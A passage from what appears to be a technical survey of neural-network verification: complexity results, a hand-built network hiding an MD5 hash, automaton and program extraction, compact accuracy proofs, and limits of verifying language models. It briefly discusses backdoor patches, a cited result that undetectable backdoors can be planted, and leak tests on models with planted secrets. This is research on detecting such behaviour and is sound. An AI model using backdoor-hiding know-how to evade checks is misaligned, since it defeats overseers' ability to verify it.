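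|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row makes p true and q false, which satisfies both clauses, and it breaks the rule.

Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 can break the rule only if the formula has a solution. The output is 1 only if both clauses are 1, so each clause must contain a condition with a positive value. t1 is positive only if x1 is above 0.5, and f1 only if x1 is below 0.5. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 therefore makes every positive condition true, which satisfies the formula.

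The two clauses "p" and "not p" have no solution. At least one of their values, t1 and f1, is always 0, so the output is always 0 and the rule holds.

With m clauses, the output unit subtracts m − 1 instead of 1. The network stays small. A similar construction in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) uses 4n + 2m + 1 units for n variables and m clauses. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, that is 1,201 units, although the variables have about 10^30 possible assignments.

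If the formula has no solution, this network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0, so testing whether two networks compute the same function is also co-NP-complete. Wurm's 2025 paper proves the same result for networks restricted to on/off units.

### Narrow networks can be hard too

This construction uses separate units for every variable and clause. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem stays just as hard even for narrow networks with a single input and four ReLU units per layer. They pack all the variables into the base-4 digits of that input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "p true, q false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, or 7/16. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between the valid inputs, which the network needs because its output is continuous and can't jump from one digit to the next.

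Such a network is narrow but deep, since it reads the digits one after another. A network with few inputs can therefore still be hard to check, even though solvers do well on the networks with two or five inputs in the verification competition. Checking is easy with one unit per layer, because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases. Whether it is easy with two or three units per layer is still an open question.

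The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Bournez and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks whose lowest output is 0 from networks whose lowest output is nearly one eighth of the number of clauses.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies layers of four units whose output is repeatedly fed back as input. With no limit on the number of repetitions, no algorithm can always determine whether such a network ever reaches a given set of values. This holds whether or not P equals NP.

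### Which questions are easier or harder?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare several questions across three types of classifier with on/off inputs. "Fast" means polynomial time in the size of the classifier:

| Question | Decision diagram | Single step unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the class? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
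| Do these input values force the class? | Fast | Fast | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | Fast | Complete for the second level |
| How many inputs give this class? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The "second level" refers to the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard complexity classes with NP and co-NP at the first level. A second-level question combines "is there" with "for every". Here, the question is whether there is a set of at most k pixels such that the predicted class stays the same for every setting of the other pixels. Even checking one proposed set is co-NP-complete.

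This helps explain why smallest sufficient reasons were so much harder to compute than minimal ones. Ignatiev and colleagues' method needs only one solver call per pixel to find a minimal reason. No method can find a smallest reason with a polynomial number of calls unless the hierarchy collapses, meaning that its higher levels are no harder than a lower one. Researchers consider this unlikely.

Wurm's 2026 paper makes the same argument about backdoors. A backdoored network gives a chosen answer whenever the image contains a certain patch, whatever the rest of the image shows. The three white pixels that force the answer 0 in the compiled USPS classifier work like such a patch, although nobody planted them. Deciding whether such a patch exists, given its position and a limited set of pixel values, is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

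#P is the class of counting problems that correspond to NP, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Barceló and colleagues show that for ReLU networks, even a good approximate count is out of reach in polynomial time under standard assumptions. The approximate counters described earlier don't contradict this, because they rely on solver calls that can each take exponential time.

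Compiling a network into a decision diagram makes three of the four questions fast to answer, as the decision diagram column shows. But building the diagram is NP-hard even for a single step unit, according to Shi and colleagues.

For a single step unit, it is easy to check whether given values for some of the inputs force the class. One sets each free input to whichever value pushes the sum furthest towards the other class and sees whether the class changes. The global question is whether a set of inputs always determines the class, whatever values those inputs have. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that this is co-NP-hard to answer even for one unit. A counterexample is a combination of values for those inputs that leaves the sum close enough to the threshold for the free inputs to put it on either side, and there may be exponentially many combinations to consider.

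**Sets of rules.** We can also ask whether any network could obey all the rules in a set, and whether the rules determine the output for every input. Wurm's 2025 paper proves that both questions are co-NP-hard for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules. The proof for the first question uses one rule that requires the output to be 0 everywhere and others that require it to be 1 wherever a given formula is true. These rules conflict exactly when some input makes the formula true. Wurm gives no upper bound, so the questions might be harder still. Monotonicity rules never conflict and never determine the output, because every constant function obeys all of them.

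Shi and colleagues prove that computing average robustness, the average number of input flips needed to change a decision, is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Take any formula F and add a new variable s to make "F and s". Every input that satisfies the new formula needs exactly one flip, because switching off s makes the formula false. The total number of flips for these inputs therefore equals the number of solutions of F. The proof is about logical formulas, but it also applies to networks because a ReLU network can reproduce any formula without being much larger.

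If P equaled NP, every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including finding the smallest reasons, could be solved in polynomial time, though counting might still be hard.

### Are the hard cases artificial?

These proofs show only that some networks are hard to check. They use networks that encode logical formulas, which are unlike the networks people would train to read digits. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on worst cases as a limitation. As we saw earlier, solvers have answered local queries about networks with tens of thousands of ReLU units in seconds.

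Small random changes to a network's weights might also make a hard case easy. The simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems, but in 2004 Spielman and Teng proved that its average time is polynomial after small random changes to the numbers in any problem. The same might be true of networks if the hard cases similarly depend on exact weights.

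*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that exact verification can remain hard after small Gaussian noise is added to a network's parameters. An adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. If a complete verifier had a polynomial average running time for every network the adversary could choose, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The theorem assumes that they can't, which is a slightly stronger assumption than P differing from NP.

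Soltanalian's proof starts from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. The proof needs this large gap because the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. If the best assignment failed only one clause, the "yes" and "no" cases would differ by a fixed amount, which the noise could hide.

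The network has one hidden layer with four ReLU units per clause, plus one spare unit. Its highest output is a third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. With 600 clauses, the highest output is 200 for a formula of the first kind and at most 180 for one of the second kind. The rule to check is "the output never exceeds 190", so noise can change the answer only by shifting the output by at least 10. The probability of such a shift is at most e^−75, which is less than one in 10^32.

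The theorem concerns the worst choice of network, so it does not show how hard it typically is to check a rule in a trained network. Soltanalian also notes that it does not rule out fast methods when few units are unstable, as is usual in successful local queries.

In Soltanalian's network, the difficulty of a query depends on the range of inputs it covers. If every input can vary from 0 to 1, nearly all the hidden units are unstable. Three of the four units for each clause switch on or off when an input crosses 0.5. If a local query allows only inputs within 0.1 of an image whose pixels are all 0 or 1, no input can cross 0.5, so these three units are stable. The fourth unit only lowers the output, so maximising the output pushes that unit down to its correct value without a 0/1 variable, and the query can be solved as a single linear program.

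But local queries can also be hard. If we multiply the first-layer weights in Wurm's construction by five and adjust the biases, inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 are enough to encode the whole formula. Checking whether any image within 0.1 of a uniform grey one breaks the rule is then as hard as solving the formula. So although local queries have been fast on trained networks, especially those trained to resist small changes, they aren't guaranteed to be fast on every network.

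A different question is whether a rule holds for every network whose weights lie within given ranges, which matters for hardware that stores weights imprecisely. The obstacle is that unknown weights multiply unknown unit outputs, as they also do when training with a mixed-integer program. Wurm's 2026 paper shows that this question probably lies outside the polynomial hierarchy, even if the ranges are narrow.

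### A network that computes a hash function

The trading firm Jane Street built a network by hand and published it with all its weights as a puzzle. The network reads a short text and outputs 0 for almost every input, and the challenge was to work out what it does. A student whom the firm calls Alex eventually solved it.

The last two layers compare 16 whole numbers with 16 fixed targets. For a number v and its target x, they compute:

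max{0, v − x − 1} − 2·max{0, v − x} + max{0, v − x + 1}

This equals 1 if v = x and 0 for any other whole number. The final unit adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if all 16 numbers match. Wurm's output unit uses the same method to check that every clause is true. Finding an input that gives 1 is the same as finding a counterexample to the rule "the output is always 0".

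Alex wrote the network as an integer program, but the solver did not finish. Many units only copied a value from the previous layer, others could never receive a negative sum, and some had the same inputs as another unit. Alex removed or merged these units, which reduced the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish.

Alex then calculated bounds layer by layer and found that many units could take only a few values, such as 0 and 1. This made a SAT version practical, with 200,000 variables. After a day, the solver had reduced these to 20,000, but then it made no further progress.

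Alex guessed that the network contained a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, because someone had designed it to be an interesting puzzle. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which suggested a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Alex ran some texts through the network, compared the second-to-last layer with several common hash functions, and found that it matched MD5.

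The biases in that layer contained the target hash, so Alex only had to find a text that produced it. The firm had deliberately made this easy by choosing two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex first tried a list of the 10,000 most common words, which failed, but a longer list worked.

The network matched MD5 on a few texts, but that did not prove it always computes MD5. Alex found that it gives the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters because of a mistake in how it stores the length. The firm had not known about the error.

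The puzzle shows that a network can defeat general-purpose solvers even when every weight is public and most of the redundant units are gone. The case is artificial, since ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a hash function, but someone could build one in to hide a behaviour. Wurm's 2026 paper cites a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect.

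## Can small networks that read sequences be turned into automata or programs?

Researchers have turned several small sequence-reading networks into automata or short programs, but they have rarely proved that the result matches the network. The existing proofs mostly cover short inputs, or programs that did not come from an ordinary trained network.

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and combines it with its hidden state, a list of numbers from the previous step, to get the next hidden state. A mixed-integer program would need a separate copy of each unit's variables for every step. For a network with 50 ReLU units reading words of 10 symbols, that means 500 copies, and a rule proved for those words could still fail for words of 11 symbols.

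An automaton or a program with a loop avoids this limit. An automaton needs only a table of the next state for each state and symbol, and a list of the states in which it accepts the word read so far. A program can also count to any number.

### Automata from recurrent networks

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts automata with L*, an algorithm from 1987. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given word is accepted, and running the network on the word gives the answer. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a word it classifies incorrectly.

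Suppose a network has learned to accept words made of a's and b's that never contain "aa". It accepts the empty word, "a" and "b", so L* has no reason to tell them apart and proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The word "aa" is a counterexample. L* now also checks what happens when another "a" follows each word:

| Words | Network's answer | Answer with another "a" added |
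|---|---|---|
| empty, b, ab | accept | accept |
| a | accept | reject |
| aa, aaa, aab | reject | reject |

Making each row a state gives a correct automaton. Reading "a" moves it from the first state to the second and from the second to the third. Reading "b" moves it back to the first state, unless it is in the third state, which it never leaves.

Equivalence queries are harder, because a hidden state is a list of real numbers and can take endlessly many values. Weiss and colleagues group the hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state, which gives a second automaton to compare with the one from L*. At first there is only one region. After reading "a", the L* automaton is in its second state, but the other automaton has not moved. The first two L* states differ in what happens after another "a", so the program runs "a" and "aa" through the network:

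- If the network disagrees with the L* automaton on either word, that word is a counterexample, and L* continues from there.
- If the network agrees with the L* automaton on both, as it does here, the region is too coarse. The program splits it, so that the hidden states before and after the first "a" fall in different regions, and starts the comparison again.

The process ends when the two automata agree. Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified it. But the automata's agreement doesn't prove that they match the network, because the program computes each region's transitions from a single hidden state, and other hidden states in the region may behave differently. In one experiment, the process stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

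The networks were trained in the ordinary way and had up to 500 numbers per hidden state. For each of seven standard test languages, such as "words without 000", the method found the right automaton in under two seconds. It also recovered exactly the intended language for 36 of the 54 networks trained on random languages. On samples of 1,000-symbol words, the automata extracted from one group of these networks agreed with the networks about 99.9% of the time.

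The counterexamples the method finds are more conclusive than the automata it extracts. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. The method soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the method never found a useful automaton for this network. The last complete one had 134 states and did little better than chance at predicting the network's answers on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

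### From hidden states to Python code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, aimed for programs instead. Their method, MIPS, has five steps:

1. Train recurrent networks of various sizes on a task, and look for the smallest that makes no mistakes on a test batch of 65,536 examples.
2. Rewrite the weights in a simpler form that computes the same function, then round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
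3. Look for tight clusters or a regular grid among the hidden states, and label them with bits or whole numbers.
4. List how each labelled state changes with each input, and search for a short formula that fits the list.
5. Put the formulas into a Python loop.

For the third step, suppose a network with a single hidden number produces the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, and each value equals 1.5n + 0.2 for n = 1, 2, 4 or 5, so the network is probably storing those whole numbers.

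In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which two bits can encode. One bit was the output and the other was the carry. At each position, the extracted program takes three bits, the two input bits and the previous carry. It outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and carries a 1 if at least two are. This is standard binary addition, and the rule for the carry is an M-of-N rule.

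MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Its success depended heavily on the kind of formula the task called for:

| Formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of whole numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Logical formula on bits | 15 | 10 |
| Other formula on whole numbers | 27 | 5 |
| Outside the method's scope | 2 | 0 |

Extraction typically failed because the hidden states did not give a clean list of discrete values. Sometimes, as with the difference between two absolute values, the states were close to a grid but noisy, so a few entries in the list were wrong and no short formula fitted it. In other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stored information in continuous quantities, so the states did not form a grid.

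Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the extracted adder is correct for every pair of 10-bit numbers. The proof covers only the program, and the evidence that the network matches the program comes from tests. There are only about 1.05 million such pairs, so they could feasibly have checked the network against the program on all of them.

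### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, handle all the positions in a sequence in parallel and use attention to move information between them. For a given position, an attention head computes a score s_j for each position j that it can draw on, usually that position and all earlier ones. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

w_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

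The output is the weighted average w_1·v_1 + … + w_n·v_n, where v_j is a list of numbers computed from position j. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Both the weights and the v_j depend on the input, so attention has both obstacles to linear constraints described earlier, exponentials and products of unknowns. In most transformers, an ordinary feedforward layer then processes each position separately.

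### Transformers built to be readable

One way around this is to restrict the transformer. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues introduced Transformer Programs, in which each attention head must follow a discrete rule by the end of training. A head either copies a value from one matching position or adds up the values from all matching positions, for example to count them. Training starts with soft mixtures of the possible rules and gradually sharpens them until a program can convert the network into Python code.

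In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested such networks on nine tasks. One task is to replace each value in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. The extracted program got every sampled test right, but the SMT solver Z3 helped find an input on which it fails. Given seven copies of 4, it answers 6 at every position. In the code, one can see that the program counts to seven correctly but cannot output 7, because no training example required that answer.

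Lee and colleagues then ran a second network of the same design on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42 of them, or about one in 8,000. They added examples with larger counts to the training data and trained five new networks, which all got every sequence right. This proves that the five networks are correct for lengths one to seven, but not for longer sequences.

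The restrictions can also reduce accuracy. In an addition task, a partly trained network that still used soft mixtures got 90.5% of the answers completely right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2%. Even readable code is not always understandable. For a task that ranks values by frequency, Lee and colleagues could trace individual errors through the code but could not work out the overall algorithm.

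### Proofs for every length

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, prove statements about words of any length. They use C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, which other researchers have shown to be closely related to what transformers can learn. This C-RASP program recognises balanced brackets:

- L = the number of "[" so far
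- R = the number of "]" so far
- V is true if L < R
- accept if V has never been true and L = R

The program rejects "[]][" because V was true after the third symbol, even though L and R are both 2 at the end.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for control software, in which each count is its previous value plus 0 or 1. A tool called Kind2 can then try to prove a statement by induction, checking whether it holds at the first symbol and whether, if it holds at one position, it also holds after any next symbol.

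One experiment used a search to look for a small C-RASP program equivalent to a given reference program. Whenever Kind2 found a word on which the two programs differed, that word was added to the examples guiding the search. Within a five-minute limit, the search found a program that was proved equivalent to the reference for 15 of 18 languages. The proofs cover words of every length, but the experiment did not involve a trained transformer.

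Such a proof is also only as good as the reference program. The appendix describes one language as the words with at least as many a's as b's, but the program printed for it accepts words with at most as many a's as b's.

C-RASP cannot express some simple languages, such as the set of words with an even number of a's. A two-state automaton can recognize that language, and MIPS extracted a one-line rule for the equivalent task on bits. Checking C-RASP programs is undecidable in general, so Kind2 cannot always give an answer.

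Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They prove that a program in a language related to RASP can reproduce such a transformer exactly if its layer normalisation, a rescaling step that depends on the input, can be replaced with a fixed linear step. The exact program has a variable for every path that information can take through the network, so its size grows exponentially with the number of layers.

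To make the program readable, they remove parts that have little effect and replace others with simple standard operations. They accept the result if it gives the same predictions as the transformer on at least 90% of test inputs. This often gave a short program, such as one that counts brackets, when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in training, but it failed when the transformer did not work on longer inputs. As with the lists of regions for ReLU classifiers, the exact description is too long to read, and the readable one is approximate.

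### Proving accuracy from the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) study transformers with ordinary training. They work out how a network operates and use this to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs, without replacing the network with a program.

Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no feedforward layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The head's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the input number, so a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number 1 smaller. The head then copies what it attends to. For the input 5, 9, 10, 3, about 77% of the weight goes to the 10 and 22% to the 9, so the transformer outputs 10.

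The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. Another proof takes much less computation because it checks only sequences with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on all such sequences made from an input's values, it is also right on that input. For 5, 9, 10, 3, this means checking sequences such as 5, 5, 10, 3 and 9, 9, 10, 3.

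Proofs that need even less computation use the finding that the scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for that group.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three values | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
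| Also simplify the last number's direct effect, with a careful error limit | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a crude error limit | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the work by another factor of only 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. These figures are averages over the 151 networks, whose true accuracy is the 99.92% in the first row.

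The crude error limit fails because the weights contain small irregularities that nobody can explain. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless that total can be ruled out.

The same problem affects the attention scores. The table of scores is the product of four matrices, and one simple pattern, that larger numbers score higher, accounts for nearly all of it. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors mostly cancel, but they had simplified the matrices to avoid that work. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't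 build up.

For proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose scores were closer to the simple pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter guarantee. The guarantee applies to the share of inputs the network answers correctly, so even a guarantee of 95% does not establish a rule that holds for every input. Each proof also covers only one input length. Gross and colleagues chose a length of four for the main experiment because it was the longest for which they could still run every input.

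Later work extends the approach to feedforward layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. It explains the ReLU layer as a form of numerical integration, where a sum over many units approximates the area under a curve, and supports this explanation with a formal proof. Earlier analyses had either left the layer unexplained or listed its output for every input.

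*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could, in principle, build such a proof for a network with several layers. A crosscoder is a second network that breaks the activity of several layers into shared features. The proof would need a limit on the error in each layer. This limit would be the new error from that layer plus the error from the layer before, with the earlier error multiplied by the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If each layer could double a difference, an error in the first layer could grow about a thousandfold over the next ten.

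## Why does exact translation fail for large language models?

Large language models have too many units for exact translation, use arithmetic that linear constraints cannot express, and accept inputs that are hard for a solver to narrow down. Better solvers or modified models could ease all three problems. But nobody has a definition that a solver could use for the properties people most want to check, such as honesty, and it is harder to see a way around that.

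### Size

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 3,072 feedforward units each, or 36,864 in total. It applies all of them to every token (a word or word fragment). An exact translation for a text of 1,024 tokens, the longest it accepts, would therefore need variables for about 38 million units. DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024 whose weights anyone can download, uses about 1.1 million feedforward units per token, and some later open models are larger.

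These numbers alone do not rule out a proof. Tjeng and colleagues' largest classifier had 107,496 ReLU units, more units than GPT-2 small uses to read two tokens. But their queries were local, and only about 1,900 of the units were unstable. When Fischetti and Jo allowed every possible image, their solver already had trouble with 70 units. Many rules people want for language models are also global. For example, "the model never reveals this password" covers every prompt.

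Size is thus a matter of degree, but if the work doubles with each unstable unit, faster solvers alone will not make exact translation feasible for large language models.

### Attention and normalisation

A ReLU classifier becomes a linear formula once we know which of its units are on, but a transformer remains nonlinear even when we know which of its feedforward units are on. Besides the exponentials and products described in the previous section, a transformer computes each attention score as the dot product of two vectors that both depend on the input. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the current values, which requires a square root. Many recent models also multiply two input-dependent quantities inside each feedforward unit.

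According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), softmax attention is why verification of transformers lags behind that of feedforward networks, for which practical verifiers exist. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* reports that researchers have done little work on verifying transformers so far.

One solution is to replace softmax with sparsemax, introduced in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, it subtracts 0.3 and gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. Once we know which weights are zero, the others are linear in the scores, so 0/1 variables can describe sparsemax much as they describe a ReLU unit.

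Liao, Cheng and colleagues (*Are Transformers More Robust?*, 2022) used this to check a small transformer that warns drivers when a car is about to leave its lane. The transformer had one layer and about 1,600 units, and its input was 14 measurements at each of ten time steps. They also replaced layer normalisation with a version that does not divide. Attention still multiplied variables together, so the mixed-integer program had quadratic constraints, which usually make it harder to solve than a linear one. The program had about 2,500 0/1 variables, even though only the last time step could change.

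On five test inputs, the solver took an average of 2,367 seconds. Tightening the bounds on sparsemax and searching the smallest changes first reduced the average to 223 seconds. Liao and colleagues then compared five transformers with five ordinary ReLU networks of similar size, using 20 inputs per network. For all 100 inputs to the ReLU networks, the solver proved that no change totaling 0.01 or less could alter the prediction. It proved this for only 69 of the 100 transformer inputs, although the transformers were generally slightly more accurate.

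### Changing the model to make it provable

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, also removed the products in the attention scores. The first experiments used a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. One task was to choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one, and another was to do the same with brackets. Each task had only 128 possible inputs, so running the model on all of them would have been enough to check its answers. The solver also proved that the choice stays the same if each number in the model's final internal state changes by up to 0.01.

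Somani then trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with sparsemax in place of softmax and a function similar to ReLU in place of GELU, and later removed its layer normalisation. Together, these changes increased the average log loss only slightly, from 3.13 to 3.21. The attention scores still contained products, so Somani replaced the important attention heads with short programs that choose positions by fixed rules.

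The part of the model that Somani finally verified consists of the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens), the first feedforward layer and one of these programmed heads. It chooses the right closing quotation mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Checking the list took 67 seconds and needed no search, because each prompt reduced to a calculation with exact fractions. The proof covers only those prompts, and the same part of the model chooses the wrong mark for at least one prompt outside the list.

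The proof also doesn't explain how the unmodified model closes quotations. When Somani switched off the two attention heads that seemed most important, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts, so it must have had another way to do the task. For brackets, Somani looked for a small part of the original model that was always right. The first candidate got 247 of 256 new prompts right, and the second got 255 of 256. The third made no mistakes on 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 of the model's heads.

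If the model can't be changed, a verifier can calculate bounds on the output of softmax. *Vertex-Softmax* finds the tightest possible bounds when the verifier has only a separate range for each score, but separate ranges don't capture any relationship between the scores. Suppose attention averages the values 1 and 0, and both scores lie between 0 and 1. These ranges allow an average as high as 0.73, which occurs when the first score is 1 and the second is 0. But if the two scores are always equal, the average is always 0.5. The same kind of looseness made the first relaxation of the two-pixel network useless.

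### Why text is harder than images

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to run it on all of them. Yet solvers can prove rules about some MNIST digit classifiers, which have far more possible inputs, so the number of inputs doesn't explain why exact translation fails for language models.

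A bigger difference is that text cannot be changed slightly, the way an image can by making a pixel a little darker. In many local queries, changes that small keep most units stable. Replacing "now" with "not" swaps one whole list of numbers for another, and no text lies in between.

A verifier can allow small changes to the embeddings themselves, but most of the points in that range correspond to no text. If the range is wide enough to include another real token, few units may stay on or stay off throughout it. One could instead list a few replacements for each word, but five options for each of 20 words give 95 trillion texts, and each replacement could still switch many units on or off.

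If the set of prompts is small enough, one can run them all. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, did this with language models in which they had planted secrets. For each secret, they ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of those cases.

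Even this kind of check depends on the software. Running the prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict in one of 48 cases, likely because batching changes the order in which the computer adds and rounds numbers.

### What theory rules out

If texts can be any length, some questions about transformers have no general algorithm. One is whether any text makes a given transformer produce a certain output. This is the basic question in testing a rule, since such a text could be a counterexample. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that this question is undecidable for a common idealised transformer, in which each attention head averages only the positions with the highest score.

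*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves undecidability for a much simpler softmax model that ignores token order. No algorithm can always decide whether such a model accepts at least one text. The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can always decide whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. The model can count the a's, b's and c's in a text and check whether the counts solve a given equation, so it accepts at least one text exactly when the equation has a solution.

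Models that write out intermediate steps before answering are at least as hard to analyse. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that such transformers can carry out any computation if the number of steps is unlimited.

Real models have a maximum text length and store numbers with limited precision, so in principle one could run them on every possible input. Sälzer and colleagues show that with a maximum length, the question is NP-complete, like finding a counterexample for a ReLU network, if running time is measured against the maximum length itself rather than the number of digits needed to write it. Both problems are therefore hard in the worst case, so the theory doesn't explain why solvers can handle some digit classifiers but not language models. The practical difference comes from size, attention and the type of input.

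Limited precision alone helps much less. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can count up to 2^(2^N). For N = 10, that number has 309 digits. The shortest text that triggers a behaviour can therefore be far too long to find by testing. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions, deciding whether any such text exists takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

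Feng and Stiller identify a type of transformer that is easy to check. Suppose a model has one attention head and answers "yes" if its weighted average is more than 0.5. Each position i has a positive weight b_i and a value v_i, which depend only on the token there. The condition for "yes" is

(b_1·v_1 + … + b_n·v_n) / (b_1 + … + b_n) > 0.5

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting terms gives

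b_1·(v_1 − 0.5) + … + b_n·(v_n − 0.5) > 0

Each token now contributes its own term, so the text most likely to give "yes" has the token with the largest term at each position. Finding that text for ten positions and GPT-2's vocabulary means comparing about 500,000 terms instead of 10^47 texts.

With two heads, the condition contains a sum of two fractions. Removing both denominators multiplies terms from different positions, so the best token at one position depends on the tokens at the others. Feng and Stiller prove that exact checking is then co-NP-complete. It is also co-NP-complete for two layers with one head each, even if the winning answer always leads by a reasonable margin. GPT-2 small is much larger than either case, with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

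### Properties without a formula

For a digit classifier, the constraint that describes a broken rule can be as simple as "the score for 9 is higher than the score for 3". Nobody knows how to write "the answer is dishonest" as a constraint on a language model's outputs, because dishonesty depends on what the answer means, whether it is true and what the model has learned about the subject.

Researchers have to replace such properties with something a computer can check. Feng and Stiller count an output as a leak if a fixed program recognises the secret in it. The program can look for translations or coded versions of the secret, but the definition doesn't cover leaks that no fast program could recognise.

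In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) mostly use lists of forbidden words to identify harmful answers. One of their prompts asks for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and an answer counts as harmful if it names any of three programs. A refusal that named one of them would count as harmful, but an answer that helped by naming only a different program would not. Their method also allows a second neural network to judge the answers, but the guarantee would then be about that network's verdicts, including its mistakes.

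Faster solvers would not help with this problem. Some useful properties do have exact definitions, such as never printing a particular password or always producing valid code.

### Rules too long to read

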